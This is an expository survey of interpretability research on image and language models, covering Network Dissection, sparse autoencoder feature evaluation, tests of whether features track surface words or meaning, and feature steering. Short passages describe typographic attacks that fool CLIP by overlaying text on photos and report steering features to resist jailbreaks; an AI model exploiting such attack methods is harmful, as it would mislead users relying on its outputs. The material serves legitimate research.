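The levels are ordered mainly by how much a viewer needs to know, which differs from both concreteness and generality. For example, "the statue of Justice on the Old Bailey" is at a later level than "statue" but is less general. The scheme puts chair and furniture at the same level because both are generic objects, but it separates them from stripes, which belong to form, and from justice, which belongs to the abstract levels. Researchers who grade units in image models use a shorter list of categories, such as texture, object and scene.

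### Predicting the ratings by machine

People can't rate every concept that a set of millions of features might contain, so researchers have trained programs to predict the ratings. Rabinovich, Sznajder and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Concept Abstractness Using Weak Supervision*, trained theirs without human ratings. They assumed that English words ending in "-ism" or "-ness" are usually abstract and that other words are usually concrete. In their own check, 93% of the first group were abstract and 81% of the second were concrete.

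They then collected about 800,000 Wikipedia sentences containing these words and replaced each word with the same placeholder, so the programs had to learn from the surrounding text. The best program's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 for single words, 0.67 for two-word phrases and 0.49 for three-word phrases. People also agreed less with one another about longer phrases. Five sentences per word were enough for a correlation of 0.68.

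Köper and Schulte im Walde extended such predictions to a much larger vocabulary of 3 million English words and phrases in *English Abstractness / Concreteness Ratings*. More concrete terms score higher, with 9.65 for "razor blade" and 0.08 for "ideals".

In the 2018 study, words such as "movement", "century" and "doctrine" were unusually common near abstract words, so a program could estimate abstractness from them without representing what any of the concepts meant. A feature whose activation rises with the abstractness of a passage could likewise be responding to this vocabulary.

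Language models can rate words, but they describe abstract concepts differently from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and word associations. Then they checked whether the models used each category for the same nouns as people did.

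The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while two groups of people would have had a correlation of about 0.97. Models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. The human answers in this experiment were about German words, which could have lowered the match, but a second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result (0.37, against 0.92 between people).

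The models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the property and asked for a rating. For 751 nouns and 14 properties, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of 0.87. Larger models did better on this task. The models evidently have much of the relevant information but, when they answer freely, don't use it as people do.

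The study didn't test label writing, but explainer models also give open-ended answers when they describe what a feature's examples have in common. A model that tends towards word associations might describe the examples' vocabulary and leave out the emotion or situation behind it. A simple check would be to have the model also rate the examples on named properties.

Chlapanis and colleagues also searched two sizes of Gemma 3 for autoencoder features that follow the human ratings. For most properties, the activation of the best-matching feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Amplifying the feature for social content in the smaller model made it produce more social properties. The top examples showed that some of the best-matching features also activate on words outside their category, so a feature can follow the ratings for a property without representing only that property.

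### What a picture can convey

Pictures work best at the levels of form. A small patch can show the width, angle and contrast of a set of stripes, while the label "striped texture" leaves out these details. Because the whole pattern fits in a small area, a heatmap or a crop can isolate it. Synthesised images can also be useful here, since the viewer doesn't need a realistic scene.

Objects are easy to picture, but a picture alone doesn't show how general the feature is. A photograph of a wooden chair could stand for "chair", "furniture", "wood" or "a place to sit". If the other examples include a wardrobe and a metal lamp, the feature can't be "chair" or "wood". Finding the limits of the category also requires pictures that don't activate the feature, such as a park bench or a car seat. If the feature represents a specific object, the viewer has to recognise it, so someone who has never seen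 the Old Bailey would need a caption.

Concreteness is only a rough guide to whether a picture will help. Sweetness is concrete in Brysbaert and colleagues' sense, because one can explain it by giving someone sugar, but a photograph of sugar could just as well stand for whiteness or baking. Sounds have the same problem. Text can at least name these sensations, though neither text nor images can reproduce them.

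A picture of an abstract concept usually depends on a convention, such as scales standing for justice. If a feature's top examples are twenty statues holding scales, the feature could represent justice, courts, statues or scales. A photograph of kitchen scales would help test whether it represents scales, but it is hard to think of a photograph that shows justice without any of its usual symbols and that every viewer would read in the same way.

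A passage of text can easily convey justice without mentioning courts, scales or the word "justice". For example, it can describe a landlord who keeps a tenant's deposit for no reason and a neighbour who makes him return it. A reader who finds several such stories among a feature's examples has good reason to think that the feature responds to more than a word or a symbol. But if every passage contains the word "justice", text has no advantage over pictures of scales, because the reader can't tell whether the feature would activate without the word.

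## Grading visual features against annotated concepts

Researchers can test whether a unit in an image model responds to a texture, an object or a whole scene by running the model on images in which people have labelled all three. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Network Dissection*. They merged several image collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

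Most labels for objects, parts and materials are masks, which mark the exact pixels that show the concept. Labels for textures and scenes apply to a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

### Measuring the overlap

The researchers first turn a unit's activations into a mask too. They find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection, and count everything above that level as active. They then enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and compare it with the mask for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

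$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Here $M_k$ is the area of an image where unit $k$ is active, and $L_c$ is the area labelled with concept $c$. The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant category.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, the mask for "lamp" covers 600, and the two share 200. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the score is 200/800 = 0.25. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, and the unit counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

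By this standard, 0.25 is a very good match. With the same two areas, an overlap of 39 pixels would pass, even though nine tenths of the active area would lie outside the lamp. The best label on the list can therefore describe little of what activates the unit. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. That is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but not to trust a weak label for a particular unit.

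The activation threshold also affects how specific the labels are. Suppose brown covers 5% of all pixels and horses cover 0.5%, and a unit is most active on brown horses. If only the top 0.5% of positions count as active, the score for "brown" can't exceed 0.5/5 = 0.1, while "horse" can reach 1. If the top 4% count, "brown" can reach 4/5 = 0.8, but "horse" can't exceed 0.5/4 = 0.125.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported this effect in real units in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. One unit was selective for horses and another for paintings, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". They prefer the strict threshold because it shows what a unit is most selective for. Still, whether a unit counts as a colour detector or an object detector depends partly on the threshold they chose.

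Units matched concepts much better than arbitrary directions did. The researchers replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of those units, which keep all the information, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In the BERT experiment, by contrast, random directions had a clear theme as often as neurons did.

The models are very different, but some of the contrast may also come from how they were tested. The BERT annotators saw only the ten top sentences, whereas IoU is calculated over the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues found that one random mixture looked like a consistent head detector when judged by its top images, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit.

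### Colours first, objects later

The table shows the results for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. It counts only the units that human raters found interpretable.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
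| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Automatic labels that raters accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures account for 96% of the interpretable units in the first layer but 18% in the fifth, while the share of objects rises from 4% to 59%. Some of this shift is to be expected, because each layer combines the results of the previous one, so later units can respond to larger and more complex patterns.

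The training task also affects which detectors a network learns. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Networks trained without human labels generally had many texture detectors but few object detectors, even in the fifth layer.

Newer studies report a similar shift in other networks. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled neurons in vision transformers and found mostly colours in the early layers, many textures and materials in the middle, and objects and natural things in the late layers. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons were labelled "green", while labels in the later layers usually appeared only once or twice each. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found more textures early and more high-level concepts late in a ResNet-50. Like the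 AlexNet results, both findings are based on counts of units in each layer.

### What an object label leaves open

These counts show that later units overlap better with objects and scenes, but not that those units are independent of appearance, which is a separate sense of "abstract". For example, one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, responds to jets and to white ellipsoids. Calling it an aeroplane detector would hide the possibility that it responds to a shape and a colour.

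Zhou and colleagues also took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise objects and retrained it to recognise places. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 117 changed their label. The old and new concepts had a similar shape for 47 of these units, a similar texture for 31 and a similar colour for 18. They were similar types of object for only 13, and the other eight showed no clear pattern. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

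This suggests that even units with object labels depended heavily on appearance. It doesn't prove that the original unit responded to whiteness, because retraining changes the network's weights.

Broden's fixed vocabulary is another limit. It contains nothing more abstract than a scene, so a unit for danger would get either no label or the name of something that often appears in dangerous situations. In the researchers' simpler examples, Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score poorly on "chair". The six categories also don't measure generality, since a truck and a vehicle are both objects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, look for groupings such as trucks within vehicles by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first.

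A concept can also match a unit without being the description a person would choose. Raters saw 15 images that strongly activated a unit, with the active patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. Depending on the layer, they accepted 76% to 91% of the descriptions written by other people, but only 37% to 71% of the automatic labels. For texture units in the fifth layer, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels, so some of the late "texture detectors" in the table probably respond to something else.

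Some disagreements were about how abstract the unit is. People described one unit as detecting windows, but its automatic label was "chequered". For another unit, people wrote "horizontal lines", but the automatic label was "crosswalk". Since the raters saw only top examples, even a phrase they accepted may be too broad or too narrow for the unit.

### Annotated concepts and sparse autoencoders

Researchers now apply the same idea to sparse autoencoder features. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features from DINOv3 with the labels in ADE20K, one of the collections that make up Broden. On almost all measures, the features matched the labels better than directions from three older methods did.

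Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders of four designs, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels came from CUB, which has photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes such as bill colour or breast pattern, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

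A feature can be graded by whether it is active at all on the images that have a given label, rather than by comparing masks. An F1 score measures the match. Since an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, a small group of features can be matched to the concept together, but each feature added to the group must cover images that the earlier ones missed.

For example, suppose ten photographs show birds with striped breasts. One feature is active on six of them and no others, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 6/(6 + 10) = 0.75. A second feature is active on three of the remaining four and on one photograph that doesn't show a striped breast. One or the other is active on ten photographs, nine of them correct, so the combined score is 2 × 9/(10 + 10) = 0.90.

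A larger autoencoder has more features that could match a label by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. For one design on CLIP and COCO, the corrected score was 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. On the bird photographs, every design did much worse than a classifier trained directly on the labels. The model's activity therefore contains information about these attributes that the autoencoders don't isolate in a few features.

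A match might still come from something that merely appears alongside the concept. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a bird has one changed attribute, such as a striped breast in place of a plain one. In another 2,534, one kind of object is missing from a scene. The score for the bird pairs is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

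where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the new attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change in those matched to the old one, counting each group as either on (1) or off (0). If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum is 2. For the scenes, where the edit only removes something, it is 1.

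This score was close to zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations, and clearly higher for trained autoencoders. The matching score was also lower without training. The monosemanticity score differed little between trained and untrained autoencoders, so similarity among the images that activate a feature is poor evidence that the feature represents a concept.

A higher matching score didn't always come with a higher score on edited pairs. With one common autoencoder design on CLIP and the bird photographs, the matching score rose until the autoencoder had 2,048 features, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four designs also did worse on edited pairs at the largest sizes. The decline was milder with DINOv2, so the researchers' advice to use moderate-sized autoencoders may not suit every model.

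Groups of features matched to unedited attributes still switched on or off after an edit in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider this low, but 21% is noticeable for a change that should affect only one attribute. Some of this switching may come from faulty pictures, since a blind check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

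A feature can match a label at the wrong level. The top four images for the feature matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball. The features matched to "orange upperparts" were active on birds with orange underparts, so they apparently represented the colour but not its location.

Scores were higher for COCO's objects than for CUB's attributes. This is only weak evidence that autoencoders capture objects better than colours and patterns, because COCO has fewer concepts and they are easier to tell apart.

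### Sorting features by hand

People can also sort features without having to match them to a list of concepts. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers examined 200 autoencoder features in each layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in total. They used eleven categories:

- line, shape, colour and texture
- object, for something concrete such as a dog's nose
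- semantic, for a consistent idea that may be hard to put into one word
- background and position
- miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable.

The last group avoids a problem with Network Dissection, which gives even a polysemantic unit only one label. Broden also has no concepts for position. Some features were active at a fixed place in the image regardless of what the image showed, so they don't belong anywhere on a scale from texture to scene.

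The counts again shifted from colours and lines in early layers to objects and meanings in later ones. In the first layer, one feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with a single patch. A later feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

The researchers did the sorting themselves and checked one another's decisions, so the categories depend on their judgement of the top examples. They tested some features further. For curve detectors, they generated curves at many angles and found that each detector responded to a particular angle, which is much stronger evidence than a page of similar patches.

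Sixteen outside participants rated the interpretability of a random mixture of features and neurons, but did not sort the features. They found features clearer than neurons in every layer. Interpretability was generally lowest in the middle layers rather than falling steadily with depth. Some features in those layers seemed to represent vanishing points or the space between two objects.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar progression in *VisualScratchpad*, a tool for examining models that answer questions about images. They trained autoencoders on six of the 24 layers in a large version of CLIP. Features from the early layers responded to position, colour and simple textures, those from the middle layers to objects, and those from the late layers to whole scenes and events.

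Their evidence is a set of selected illustrations, with no count of how many features in each layer fit the description, so it can't show what is typical of a layer. It was enough for their purpose of choosing a layer with good object features for their case studies.

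## Testing whether a feature follows surface form or meaning

Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs changed one attribute of a bird and left the rest of the picture alone. Researchers can test for meaning in a similar way, by separating an idea from the words or appearance that usually go with it. For a feature that seems to respond to doubt, there are four kinds of text to try:

| | Doubt | No doubt |
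|---|---|---|
| Usual words | "It might rain, but I'm not sure." | "The word 'might' has five letters." |
| Other words | "She locked the door, drove off and came back to check it." | "The train leaves at noon." |

A feature for doubt should be active on both texts in the left-hand column, while a feature for the words that usually express doubt should be active on both texts in the top row. The two features should therefore differ only on texts like those in the top right (the usual words without doubt) and bottom left (doubt without the usual words), which top examples rarely include.

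### Candidates for a reasoning feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of text to test features that seemed to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But these solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for one of those words could stand out as clearly as a feature for reasoning.

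To find candidates in the same way, the researchers sampled 1,000 texts from a reasoning corpus and 1,000 from the Pile, and cut them to 64 tokens. One reasoning corpus contained hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and another contained questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, which measures the gap between two averages relative to the spread of the data:

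$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over the two groups. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.5, then $d$ is 0.8, which conventionally counts as a large effect. The candidates were the features with the highest $d$, usually the top 100. The team repeated the procedure in 22 configurations, which covered six language models, several layers, both reasoning corpora and two alternative ways of ranking the features.

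Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning. Its activation must also stay stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary or style. The selection step checks only the first criterion.

### Inserting a few words

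For the second criterion, the researchers found the words and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active, and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens (less than 5% of a 64-token passage) at the start, scattering them through the text or adding one three-word phrase. They then compared 500 passages containing insertions with 500 unmodified ones, and classified each feature by the largest of the eight effects.

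| Class | Effect of insertion ($d$) | Share of candidates in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10–55% |

Insertion activated between 43% and 96% of the candidates across the 22 configurations, with the first three classes combined. The paper's headline result gives the range for all 22 as 45% to 90%, but that fits only the 14 main configurations.

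The label "activated" overstates the effect in the weakest class. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that the average passage with insertions activated the feature more strongly than 58% of unmodified passages did, compared with 50% if the insertions had no effect. The strongest class is better evidence, but the share of candidates in it depends on the model. In two older Gemma-2 models, only 1% to 8% of candidates were token-driven.

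Using the largest of eight effects favours high values, but chance is unlikely to explain the result, because with 500 passages in each group the random error in $d$ is only about 0.06. The comparison passages had no insertions, which is a bigger weakness in the design. Inserting unrelated words into them would have shown how much of the effect came from disrupting the text.

The inserted words also didn't always reproduce the full response to reasoning. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, they raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on real reasoning. The averages probably nearly match because a few features have very large activations.

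### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A context-dependent feature might still respond to a style of writing that a few inserted words can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examine up to 20 of these features in each configuration and guess what pattern each one detects. For each feature, the model then wrote five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that activated the feature most.

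A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives, and then judged the feature on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any tested in the other eight configurations. One failed feature was strongly active on a passage about stocking a break room with coffee "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". It was also active on a text in which someone says "I need to" while working out how many stickers remain after giving away 4 of 7. It was barely active on a paraphrase that kept the subtraction but dropped the first-person narration. The feature evidently responds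 much more to a style of writing about a task than to the reasoning itself.

Other failures are less clear-cut. A different feature was active on instructions for crossing a mountain pass, which list what hikers must do first and what comes next. The instructions aren't reasoning as the test defines it, but they share a meaning with the feature's top examples because both describe steps towards a goal. The feature could represent planning, even though it fails as a reasoning feature.

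Some paraphrases also changed more than the style. In one original, the writer describes thinking about recent developments in AI and looking for an answer. The paraphrase instead begins by calling generative AI a fast-moving field, so a feature for thinking a question through might reasonably be inactive there.

Even a good paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words, so a feature can stay active for the wrong reason. When Lin and colleagues repeated both tests on 100 candidates from a small DeepSeek reasoning model, they added a control that keeps all the tokens but shuffles their order. They measured how much activation each version retains:

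$$R = \frac{z_{\text{version}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Here $z$ is the activation on each text. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 7 on the paraphrase, 4 on the shuffled version and 2 on an unrelated text. After subtracting the unrelated text's activation from the others, the paraphrase retains 5/8 (0.625) of the original's activation and the shuffled version retains 2/8 (0.25). The feature's score is the difference, 0.375. Lin and colleagues calculate the score from the median of each ratio over many passages. A feature for a single word would tend to score below zero, because shuffling keeps the word and paraphrasing may remove it.

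The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class, so the two tests support each other. The insertion classes therefore seem to capture a real difference between features, even if none of the context-dependent features is a pure reasoning feature.

### Why sparsity may favour a cue word

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. They divide the model's activity $h$ on a reasoning text into a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and content that varies from text to text:

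$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The cue always has the direction $v_1$. The content $g$ is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to one another, and its squared length averages 1. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each part. An idealised autoencoder already has one feature for every direction, and only has to choose activations $z$ that balance reconstruction against the sparsity penalty. The best choice moves each coordinate $x_i$ of the activity towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and removes it if it is smaller than that:

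$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each coordinate loses 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size. The content is just as large in total, but its size in any one direction shrinks as the number of directions grows:

| Directions for content | Typical size in each | Content kept | Cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|
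| 4 | 0.5 | 42% | 56% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 15% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 56% |

The theorem puts an upper limit on the content that survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\text{content}} \rVert^2 \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty. If they keep 10 and the content has 1,000 directions, they preserve at most about 17% of the content on average. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require one feature to be a special case of another.

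The theorem's weak point is its assumption that reasoning content is random and spread equally over many directions. Real reasoning has recurring parts, such as checking a sum or trying a special case, and a trained autoencoder could learn a feature for each. The theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever is constant, so it would also favour keeping a single stable direction for reasoning if one existed. It does not show that the constant part of reasoning is a word. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders learn.

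### What a failed candidate rules out

The definition is deliberately strict, and the search for counterexamples makes it stricter. Finding a few exceptions over several rounds shows that a feature is imperfect, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Running the same procedure on a feature already known to follow meaning would have helped show whether any feature can pass.

The way the features were selected also limits the conclusion. The candidates were at most 100 of the 16,384 or more features in each autoencoder, chosen because they separate two kinds of text. A feature for one particular step, such as noticing a contradiction, might be active in too few texts to rank highly. A feature that needs more than 64 tokens of context would have had little chance of being selected.

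Some evidence suggests that the selection itself favours style. In the Gemma-3 models, the 100 candidates from the mathematics corpus and the 100 from the general questions shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. A method that found features for general reasoning should produce more similar lists, although the two corpora also differ in subject.

The most serious objection is that a single feature may be the wrong unit to test. A model could represent reasoning across many features, none of which would pass the test alone. OpenAI described a comparable case in 2021. Its image model CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and suspected that the model represented it in a more complicated way.

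Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, and that they don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Their experiments give good reason not to infer that a feature represents reasoning just because it is more active on reasoning, but they don't show that the models lack a representation of reasoning.

### A photograph, a drawing and a name

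The best-known evidence that a unit can follow meaning comes from pictures. In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that each responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, such as the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar neurons in CLIP. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a face detector in the older InceptionV1 barely responded to drawings of faces or to text.

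Goh and colleagues tested a neuron for Donald Trump by hand-labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. The neuron also responded to caricatures and political slogans, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. A neuron for yellow also responded to the words "banana" and "lemon". They therefore compare these neurons to topics, which include whatever people associate with a subject.

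Text in the image makes this evidence harder to interpret. A face and a written name have no shapes in common, so a neuron that responds to both can't be a simple detector of appearance. But a written name is also a surface cue, and it can be present when the person or object isn't. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. In a similar attack by OpenAI, dollar signs activated a finance neuron and made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

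Whether a neuron that responds to Spider-Man's name has made a mistake depends on what it is taken to represent. The name alone is a good reason to be active if the neuron represents the topic of Spider-Man, but a false positive if it represents his presence in the scene. The neuron passes the test of responding to another form under both interpretations, but under the second it fails the test of staying inactive when the meaning is absent.

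A feature that seems to respond to a picture may also be responding to writing in it. Comic-book covers usually show the hero's name, so a researcher would have to remove the lettering to find out whether the drawing alone triggers the response. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to spelling. One neuron for "-ing" responds roughly according to how many letters separate the written text from that ending. Testing misspelt names and names in another alphabet would help distinguish a neuron that responds to a person from one that responds to a string of letters.

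### The same idea in another language

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. They had trained the autoencoder only on text, so its training didn't reward matching words with images, and the match must come from Claude's own activity. A photograph of the bridge doesn't need to contain writing, which makes it a cleaner test than a picture of the bridge's written name.

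These examples show that the feature isn't limited to one spelling or one kind of input, but they don't show that it is inactive on everything else. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming the feature after its strongest activations gives "a false sense of security".

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) later identified many features tied to particular languages, mostly in the middle and late layers, and showed that they influence which language a model writes in. So a model can have both language-specific features and features shared across languages, and a few striking examples can't show how common each kind is.

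*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features follow surface form or meaning, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word. For each pair of texts, Karne divided the number of features active on both by the number active on either. Two texts with 15 active features each, 8 of them shared, would score 8/22, or 0.36.

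In Gemma-3-27B, the same Serbian sentence written in two alphabets scored 0.73 on average. An English sentence and its English paraphrase scored 0.63, and Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence in the same alphabet scored 0.50. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in alphabet, language and wording, scored 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. These results don't depend on hand-picked examples, and they are strong evidence that some features follow content.

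This doesn't show that any particular feature works in every language. Karne took features whose labels described content and that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase, then counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the sentence. The table gives these misses as percentages.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
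|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. At layer 53, features were inactive on the Serbian version about four times as often as on the English paraphrase. That figure probably overstates the effect of language, because Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian. This selection can't explain the difference between the two Serbian alphabets, since it used neither.

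The pattern fits how much of each kind of text the model probably saw in training. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of recent web pages in Common Crawl, while Serbian accounts for less than 0.3%, mostly in the Latin alphabet. The experiment didn't vary the training data, though, so this explanation remains untested. A miss also doesn't mean that the model failed to understand the sentence, because Karne checked only the last token. The feature might have been active earlier and become inactive by then, or another feature may have carried the same content.

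In the English column, features that track content across two languages still missed between 7% and 15% of ordinary English paraphrases. If someone searched for paraphrases that don't activate these features, as Ma and colleagues did in the reasoning experiment, many of the features would probably fail too. The rate of misses over a fixed set of texts is therefore more informative than the existence of a few exceptions.

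### Why steering does not settle the matter

Changing a feature and watching the output may be no more direct a test of meaning if the effect is measured by looking for particular words. For doubt, researchers often look for "wait", which reasoning models tend to write before they reconsider an answer, but the word has other uses too. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before a jump in the probability of the answer, when the model is still exploring, from uses after the jump, when the model is checking or restating. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a list of phrases to detect reversals, and "wait" supplies 87% of the matches. The paper warns that the number of matches is not a count of real revisions.

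Models often appear to reconsider without changing their answer. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, but in about 87% of attempts they proposed only one distinct answer.

A feature that makes a model write "wait" may represent doubt, a habit of checking or just the word. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such features with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns features for two models together. They picked the 50 features estimated to raise the probability of "wait" most and the 50 estimated to lower it most, then steered the model with each one on a problem about prime numbers.

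Amplifying many of the features that raise the probability of "wait" soon made the model repeat "wait wait wait", and reversing them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features simply help produce the word. Other features made the model return to its starting point or finish. One made it write "I don't know" over and over. That feature may represent uncertainty, or it may only make the phrase more likely. These continuations all come from a single problem, so they suggest what each feature might represent but are weak evidence for it.

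Steering a feature can produce a useful result even if the feature has no relevant meaning. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that help a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get it to answer harmful requests. Steering with all 25 raised the rate of successful defence against one attack from 51.1% to 88.7%, but this improvement alone doesn't show that the features recognise harmful intent.

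However, 21 of the 25 features were active almost only on the first token of a plain request, so they mark a position in the text. Steering with those 21 alone gave 91.1%, while steering with the four that respond to content gave 50.4%, no better than no steering. Random directions gave 63.0% at the strength used for the 21 and 77.5% at the strength used for all 25. Part of the improvement therefore came from simply disturbing the model, so a steering experiment needs a random direction for comparison.

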